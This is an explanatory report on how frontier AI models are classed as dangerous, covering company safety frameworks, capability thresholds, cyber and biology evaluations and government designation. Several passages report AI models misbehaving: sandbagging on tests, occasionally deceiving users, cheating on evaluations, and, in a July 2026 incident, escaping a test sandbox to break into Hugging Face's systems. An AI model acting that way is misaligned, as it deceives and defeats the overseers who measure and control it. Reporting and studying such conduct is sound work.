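# How AI models are classed as dangerous, and who decides

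## What does it mean to class an AI model as dangerous?

A dangerous-capability classification is a formal judgement that an AI model can, or may be able to, enable severe harm. Depending on the class, the developer may have to guard the model's files against theft, block some requests, check who its users are, or withhold the model from the public. AI companies began making these judgements under written rules in 2023, and governments have since started making their own.

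The judgements concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The same model can draft a letter, write software or explain a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the maker of ChatGPT uses to class its models, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Spam and ordinary fraud fall far below that threshold, and companies deal with them through other rules.

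### Dual use

Most of the abilities at issue are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Computer security is the clearest example. Nearly all software contains flaws, and some of them let outsiders in. Security teams and intruders search the same code for these flaws, the teams to repair them and the intruders to exploit them. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to the people who could fix them. A model that finds zero-days quickly is useful to whichever side uses it first.

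AI has already helped defenders find and fix software flaws. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that attackers can adopt new AI tools more easily than defenders, because a hospital or power company hesitates to rely on a tool that no one has certified. It also warns that broad restrictions can slow defenders down. This is a large part of why models classed as dangerous are usually put under access controls rather than banned.

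### From threat model to consequence

A classification has five steps: a threat model, a threshold, an evaluation, a decision and a consequence. One example is GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, though much stronger models now exist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, covers all five steps.

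A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps, and which of those steps an AI model would make easier. OpenAI concentrated on long campaigns of espionage, coercion or disruption rather than everyday computer crime such as phishing and basic malware. Its staff reviewed incidents that had done severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws that worked in practice, carrying an attack through from beginning to end, and performing consistently enough to spread the damage or escape notice. If a model had those skills, attackers would no longer need to find and pay people who have them.

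A threshold is a written description of an ability that triggers extra protections or limits once a model has it. To reach OpenAI's High tier in cybersecurity, a model must remove bottlenecks that now hold back large-scale attacks. It could do so by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting important flaws. No single test can settle whether a model meets a description with words like "reasonably" in it. OpenAI therefore also set "canary" thresholds, which are scores on particular tests that serve as a warning that the model may have reached the tier.

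Then comes the capability evaluation, a test of what the model can do. OpenAI used three.

| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.3-Codex | Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Break into a program to retrieve a hidden string, at professional difficulty | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications, without seeing the source code | 90% | 87% |
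| Cyber Range | Plan and carry out a complete attack on an imitation network | 12 of 15 scenarios | 8 of 15 scenarios |

The large gain was on the Cyber Range. In one scenario the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, identify its weakness and break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the exact memory addresses. However, a "pass" meant at least one success in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks had no defenders who might have detected and removed the intruder. The security company Irregular ran a separate set of multi-stage scenarios with more realistic constraints, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them. OpenAI regarded good scores on all three of its tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High tier.

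Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI announced that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold, but that it could not rule this out and would treat the model as if it had. This means a model is classed as dangerous unless tests can rule the danger out, so the label may reflect the limits of the tests as much as the model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies likewise added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

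The last step is the consequence, which is mostly a set of safeguards to prevent misuse of a capability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse plainly malicious requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for the model's users, automated monitors also watch for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. Accounts that repeatedly attract suspicion receive strikes and go to human reviewers. People who often do sensitive security work must prove their identity through a trusted access scheme, which gives vetted users capabilities that the company withholds from others. With these measures in place, any logged-in customer could use the model despite its High classification. OpenAI has a further tier, Critical, which requires safeguards even during a model's development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next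 frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that tier for a model named Astra.

### Capability, risk and propensity

People often call a model dangerous without saying whether they mean its capability, risk, or propensity. Capability is what the model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it. Risk is what remains of that capability after safeguards, given who has access to the model. Propensity is what the model tends to do unprompted.

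A model's capabilities are distinct from its willingness to use them. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still be able to answer it, so OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. Refusals alone are also a weak barrier, because they can be bypassed with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. If testers scored refusals as wrong answers, they might class a model as harmless and later see a jailbreak uncover its abilities.

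The risk a model poses depends on who uses it as well as on what it can do. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools already available. CSIS pictures this as a ladder leading up to a gate. The rungs are the expertise, money, materials and access that a particular actor needs, and the gate is the point at which some harm becomes feasible for that actor. A state laboratory already has most of what it needs and a lone amateur has little, so the same model can make a great difference to one and hardly any to the other.

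In one biology study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The first result is evidence of uplift on one step, but not yet evidence that more people can make a weapon. The trial, in turn, doesn't show what people could do with the stronger models of late 2026.

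Risk also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw them afterwards. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can run such a model offline, without oversight. Two models with equal test scores can therefore pose quite different risks. However, once a capable open-weight model is in circulation, releasing another just like it adds little risk. Specialists call this added risk the marginal risk.

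A model's propensity to cause harm is separate from its capability, because a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, tested GPT-5.3-Codex's capability by instructing it to sabotage another AI model in a simulated setting. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for the earlier GPT-5.2. OpenAI reports that Apollo also found the model seldom deceived its users of its own accord, though the rate was not zero. In some tests it deliberately performed below its ability on biology or chemistry questions, which specialists call sandbagging. Sandbagging directly affects classification, since a model that hides what it can do may be put in too low a class.

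An incident in July 2026 showed both capability and propensity. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get material that helped them cheat on the test. The testers had wanted to measure hacking skill, and nobody had asked the models to attack a real company.

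### Three kinds of classification

In the five steps, a company classes its own model by assigning it a capability tier, such as OpenAI's High. This method directly measures what the model can do. Its weakness is that the company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and earns the revenue if the model goes on sale.

A legislature can instead define a legal category by a proxy, an easily measured quantity that roughly tracks capability. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and both the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 use it. A developer can count operations without any dispute over what "reasonably well-defended" means. But compute may be becoming a less reliable guide to capability, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the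 initial training.

The law often uses the proxy to pick out developers, then leaves them to define their own risk tiers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, sets out the wording of two such rules. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds. The EU's code of practice asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

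The remaining method is designation by a government, one model at a time. The United States adopted it in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order provides for a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A government can draw on secret knowledge of real attacks that no company has, but outsiders cannot check the result. In October 2026, Conner (2026) observed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI …* that the administration still had not made its framework public and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

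The methods use different criteria, so they can classify the same model differently. A model can fall into a legal category because of its size even though its developer's tests put it in a low tier. A smaller model that is especially good at hacking can fall outside the legal category but be put in a high tier.

### Domains and actors

METR compared twelve company policies and found three threat models more often than any others. The first is cyberattacks, which a model could automate or strengthen, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The second is biological weapons, which many companies group with chemical ones. A model could supply expertise that someone trying to build such a weapon lacks. The third is automated AI research, where a model would do the work of human researchers and speed up AI development, possibly until people cannot check the results fast enough.

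AI capabilities have advanced fastest in cyberattack. According to CSIS, this is because hacking takes place entirely on computers, and because developers find it easiest to train skills whose results they can check automatically, such as programming. Building a biological weapon still requires materials, equipment and laboratory work.

The main actors are these:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models and class them under their own policies.
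- Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also develop models and have published policies of the same kind.
- METR, Apollo Research and Irregular study or test models from outside the companies.
- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work for the US government.
- The NSA decides which models the US government designates.
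- The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers.

### Origins

The practice of holding back a language model for fear of misuse goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write a page of fairly coherent text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that the company would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI then published larger versions one by one so that people could study the effects of each, which it called a staged release. In May it released a version with 345 million parameters, partly because many others could already train something similar. This was an early form of the argument from marginal risk. OpenAI also gave the larger versions to selected partners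 for research.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model after nine months. By then a partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean either that the caution had worked or that there had been little to fear. OpenAI had no written threshold to judge GPT-2 against, and it called the exercise an experiment.

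In 2023, METR proposed that developers state in advance which capabilities would require which protections. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework. These policies are based on if-then commitments, under which the developer applies given protections or stops if a model reaches a given capability.

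Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records that they also promised "not [to] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds. The UK government also reported that 27 nations agreed at the summit to work on shared thresholds. Four more companies joined the commitments later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published company policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

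## How do AI companies define the thresholds?

Each company writes its own capability thresholds and revises them over time, because no outside body sets the wording. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced an older policy the same month, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but still used the existing thresholds to class Astra that September.

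### From a feared outcome to a written level

Companies start with the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is a causal path by which frontier AI could lead to the harm.
- Measurable: tests can track the capabilities involved.
- Severe: the harm is large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of 2021.
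- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

A risk must meet all five criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Meta uses almost the same criteria. It has no separate criterion for measurability, but it counts a risk as plausible only if testers can simulate at least one route to the harm.

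The criteria leave out some serious harms. Meta's framework excludes damage that builds up slowly or that people can partly repair. It also excludes nuclear weapons for now, because Meta considers materials a greater obstacle than expertise. Google's framework includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, while Google has an exploratory threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Meta, whose platforms scammers use heavily, is unusual in counting industrial-scale fraud as a possible catastrophe.

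Meta's treatment of zero-days shows how a company derives a threshold from a harmful outcome. Meta starts with an outcome in which attackers automatically find and exploit critical flaws in popular software, causing mass casualties or great financial loss. It then describes a threat scenario in which a model finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more, and does so with much less money or time. From this scenario, Meta identifies the capability a model would need, which is reliably exploiting flaws in large, real codebases. A model crosses the threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to the scenario.

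Google similarly traces the main paths to severe harm and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum capability a model needs to cause harm along one of them. It sets an "alert threshold" slightly lower, in case a model crosses the critical level before the next full assessment. In April 2026 it also introduced "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe.

### The cyber and biology thresholds

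The table paraphrases the thresholds in force and the main duties attached to them.

| Company and level | Cyber | Biology and chemistry | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Have sufficient safeguards before release, and protect the model's files |
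| OpenAI, Critical | Creates working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a threat without human intervention | Have safeguards during development as well, and halt development until it has specified them |
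| Google, critical level | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Gives uplift to actors with low to medium resources, adding expected harm on a severe scale | Make a documented safety case and approve it internally before outside release |
| Google, tracked level | None | Gives the same actors uplift that creates a material risk of significant harm | Assess the remaining risk and approve it internally before outside release |
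| Meta, High | Release could substantially contribute to cheap, damaging intrusions, automated zero-day attacks or mass fraud | Release could substantially contribute to weapons made by low-skilled cells or by expert groups | Release only with tested safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower" |
| Meta, Critical | Further development could itself contribute to such a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot prevent it | The same | Continue development only if the risk is within acceptable levels |
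| Anthropic, known weapons | None | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Keep its current protections or stronger ones |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | None | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat |

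Anthropic says it assesses cyber offence in tiers under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy California's law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has its own risk tiers, in addition to those in the Preparedness Framework. A company can therefore class the same model twice, once under a voluntary policy and once under a document written with regulators in mind.

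### How the wording differs in substance

The frameworks differ in how they describe the people a model might help. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google classifies actors by their resources instead of their skill. A trained virologist with little money is an expert under OpenAI's wording but a low-resourced actor under Google's. A model that helped only such people could therefore reach Google's critical level while remaining below OpenAI's High level.

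The cyber thresholds differ mainly in whether they focus on a model's autonomy or on uplift, the help it gives human attackers. Both routes to High that OpenAI names involve automation, whereas Google's threshold covers any sufficiently large boost to attackers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. A model that doubled the output of thousands of criminals but could not run an attack alone would fit Google's threshold better than OpenAI's.

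Uplift also depends on what the comparison group may use. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Meta is less consistent. It asks whether an outcome would be possible without general-purpose AI, but defines an uplift study as one in which the control group may use existing AI models.

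Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a task without AI, and that each of four model generations raises the share by five percentage points. A company that compares every model with having no AI will measure 20 points of uplift from the fourth model. A company that compares each model with the one before will measure only five points each time, and may never find that a model crossed the threshold.

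Companies also differ in what they commit to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI restricts the development of models at its Critical level. Google applies its safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, although it also recommends security for the model's files. Meta can continue to develop a Critical model once it judges the risk acceptable. Anthropic promises to maintain particular protections. It also recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

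Companies often describe security against theft with a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable thieves. Google recommends "Security Level 2+" for both cyber and biology, which covers insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It acknowledges that states might want to steal a model with strong hacking skills, but argues that defenders can adapt and that tighter security would slow innovation too much. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4, but itself commits to protections at least as strong as those it already has.

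### Vague terms and an invented test result

Many of the words that decide a classification have no agreed measure. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". "Many" could mean five systems or five hundred, and "hardened" could describe a well-run hospital network or the most secure phone on the market. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* restates the threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's phrase is "without human intervention", which is stricter. A model that needed a person's help twice in a long attack would satisfy the restatement but arguably not the original.

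"Meaningful" help to novices is just as open to interpretation. One company might require a statistically significant improvement in a trial, while another might require that novices finish a weapon they could not have finished before. Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being "a material factor", which is also vague. Google accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

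Meta defines its cyber threshold more numerically than other companies do. A model that solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each, counts as "moderate or lower". If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it High and holds back the release until it has run harder tests. The High rating becomes final if, for example, the model breaks into a simulated corporate network from beginning to end without setting off an alarm or, as an agent, exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

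A hypothetical model solves 80% of the simple challenges. It attacks ten simulated company networks with standard defences, completing four of the attacks but setting off alarms every time. It can exploit a serious flaw in a popular web server only after an engineer shows it where to look. Meta would provisionally rate the model High after the simple challenges. Meta could then lower the rating because the defences detected every attack and the model needed help with the web server. It could release the model without special cyber safeguards.

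OpenAI might decide that the four networks were reasonably hardened and class the same model as High. If it were unsure, it could still treat the model as High, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Google would have to estimate how much extra damage attackers could do with the model, and competent analysts could easily disagree about that. Anthropic would have no cyber class for it under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The four companies could therefore class the model differently even if each read its own rules correctly and accepted the test results.

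There are reasons to leave the wording open. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, it argued that fixed tests can miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often to write into policy. Even a numerical threshold can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

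In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic still had to clarify the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

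### Why cyber thresholds are hard to set

Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes cyber thresholds as hard to set and evaluate, and suitable safeguards as hard to develop. Members have to specify the point at which a model needs more testing or protection, and then need evidence that a particular model has reached it.

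Meta acknowledges in its framework that offensive and defensive cyber work are difficult to separate cleanly, so it plans to study how much a dangerous skill helps each side and to consider giving defenders special access. Google also expects automated defence to offset some of the danger. Whether a model meets the threshold can therefore change over time, since a model that can break into typical networks today might fail once their owners have used AI to repair them.

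Companies have steadier reference points for biological threats than for cyberattacks. Known pathogens do not change when a new model comes out, and Anthropic can define a catastrophic novel weapon as one whose effects match or exceed those of COVID-19. The damage from a cyberattack depends heavily on which systems fail and how quickly people restore them, so there is no comparable reference.

### How the frameworks have changed

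Anthropic has changed its approach the most. It began in 2023 with numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each pairing a level of capability with required protections. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. From October 2024, "ASL" referred only to sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when Anthropic needed them.

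Anthropic first released a model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the level is meant to make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its files harder to steal. The same month, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

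In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, Anthropic stopped using numbered levels for future models. It still uses "ASL-3" for protections it already has, but it found lists of required controls too rigid for later models. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. This lets the company respond to new threats, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether an argument is strong than to check whether a listed control exists. Anthropic acknowledges that different developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

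The rewrite also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The old policy committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic now says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". In exchange, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with an estimate of the risk that remains after safeguards. If a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the omitted information.

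Meta lowered the thresholds for its dangerous classes and loosened the consequences. A model used to qualify mainly if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it only needs to contribute substantially to one. The measure for a Critical model changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and for a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The effect depends on how demanding the safeguards are. In one example, a model must give safe answers to at least 80% of dangerous biology requests in a test, and to at least 40% when testers use a typical range of attacks. Meta may set a higher bar for riskier releases.

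Google became more cautious in its 2026 update, raising the recommended security for its cyber, manipulation and weapons thresholds and adding the lower tracked levels.

Outside assessors have given the frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The criteria came from risk management in other safety-critical industries and covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern that process. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified when they would pause development.

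The grades measure written policies, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Companies also struggle to set numerical limits for catastrophes that have never happened, whereas airlines can draw on decades of accident data. But the lack of pause thresholds is a more serious criticism, because a company can describe the conditions for stopping without knowing the exact probability of disaster. Since the study appeared, Meta and Anthropic have weakened their commitments to stop.

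### Clauses about rivals

Several frameworks let a company take its competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards for a capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

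Google can consider other public models in its ordinary risk assessment, without a special procedure. If one has reached the same level with less effective safeguards, Google's own release may add little risk. Google can also accept lower security for a model's files if similar models elsewhere are no better protected. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to tell the public when it relies on such a comparison.

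Anthropic says it will be stricter under certain competitive conditions. If it has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay further work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match or exceed those protections, and delay its own work if necessary. It may pause in other circumstances but does not commit to doing so. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors, must both approve any decision that depends heavily on the argument that rivals already pose the same risk.

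Anthropic defends this approach as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study advanced models. Google similarly argues that some protections are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them. The argument is strongest when a rival has released an open-weight model with the same dangerous ability, because withholding a second such model then protects few people.

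The argument for lowering standards to match a rival is weaker when the rival runs its model on its own computers. The rival could still fix its safeguards or withdraw the model, and a second company that lowers its standards reduces the pressure to do either. Two poorly guarded models can also be more dangerous than one, because an attacker blocked by one company can turn to the other. If each company measures only the risk it adds to what its competitors have already released, every release may look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising.

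These clauses also depend on information that companies rarely have. A developer can test a rival's public model for jailbreaks, but it cannot easily inspect the rival's monitoring or the security of its files. The developer also has a commercial reason to believe that the rival is careless. OpenAI's clause is harder to abuse than Google's because it requires OpenAI to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival, so outsiders can at least challenge the comparison. But OpenAI still decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

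## How do testers find out what a model can do?

Testers have five main sources of evidence: written questions, hacking challenges, simulated networks, trials with human participants, and expert judgement. Questions, challenges and networks measure what a model can do alone, while trials measure how much the model helps a person. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test cyber capabilities before adding safeguards, to find the most a model can do, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards help. They also test shortly before release, because late training can change the results. The Forum says it is still unclear which combination of results would show whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold.

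### Question benchmarks

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Software can mark a model's answers, so testers can run the same set on every new model and compare the scores.

A prominent biology test is the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones. Four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024, so guessing seldom works. The expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them, even on questions in their own specialities.

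This score shows that the model had the knowledge, but not that a beginner could use it. An organiser of a later laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says they ran it because of this gap. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks also tend to use tidier material than scientists see in practice. OpenAI tried to correct this in November 2026 with BioBasicsBench, which it describes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. In the benchmark's 100 tasks, the model interprets raw data from routine experiments but does no physical work.

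Another weakness is contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate its ability. Leaks can also affect human participants. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a few participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. Secret questions, like those in the classified US benchmark, are less likely to leak.

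### Hacking challenges

Capture-the-flag challenges and exploit benchmarks, both of which OpenAI used on GPT-5.3-Codex, are easy to mark, because the attack either works or fails.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used capture-the-flag challenges to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. AISI averaged five runs and allowed up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

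These challenges are becoming too easy for the strongest models. Specialists call a test saturated when a model scores so highly that the test can no longer measure improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reported that this OpenAI model averaged 100% both on network attack challenges and on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two sets are now saturated, but the set on evading detection can still separate stronger models from weaker ones, since Astra scored 52% on it and Sol 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

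AISI met the same problem when it tried to measure how quickly models were improving. It estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this length had doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the results gave a rough minimum for its ability but no useful maximum.

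Models can also inflate their scores by breaking the rules. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI found that every model it checked sometimes attempted a shortcut, such as searching the internet for a solution. AISI's staff check for inflated scores by reading the records of its published tests, which takes time. They know of no shortcut that has raised a score in those tests, but AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

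### Simulated networks

A hacking challenge usually tests one skill, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across many computers. Testers therefore also build imitation networks, called cyber ranges.

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. The abstract of its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours for an expert. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

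AISI has since tested newer models and built harder ranges. The table shows how often each model completed an entire exercise.

| Model | Exercise | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
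| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of reliability. Three successes in ten could come from a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. The rise from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck.

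The Last Ones was also easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model started with access to the network, no defenders tried to stop it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. "Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computing part of the network and could not complete the exercise. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version completed the exercise.

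AISI then spent five months preparing Zero Energy, a range that represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026).

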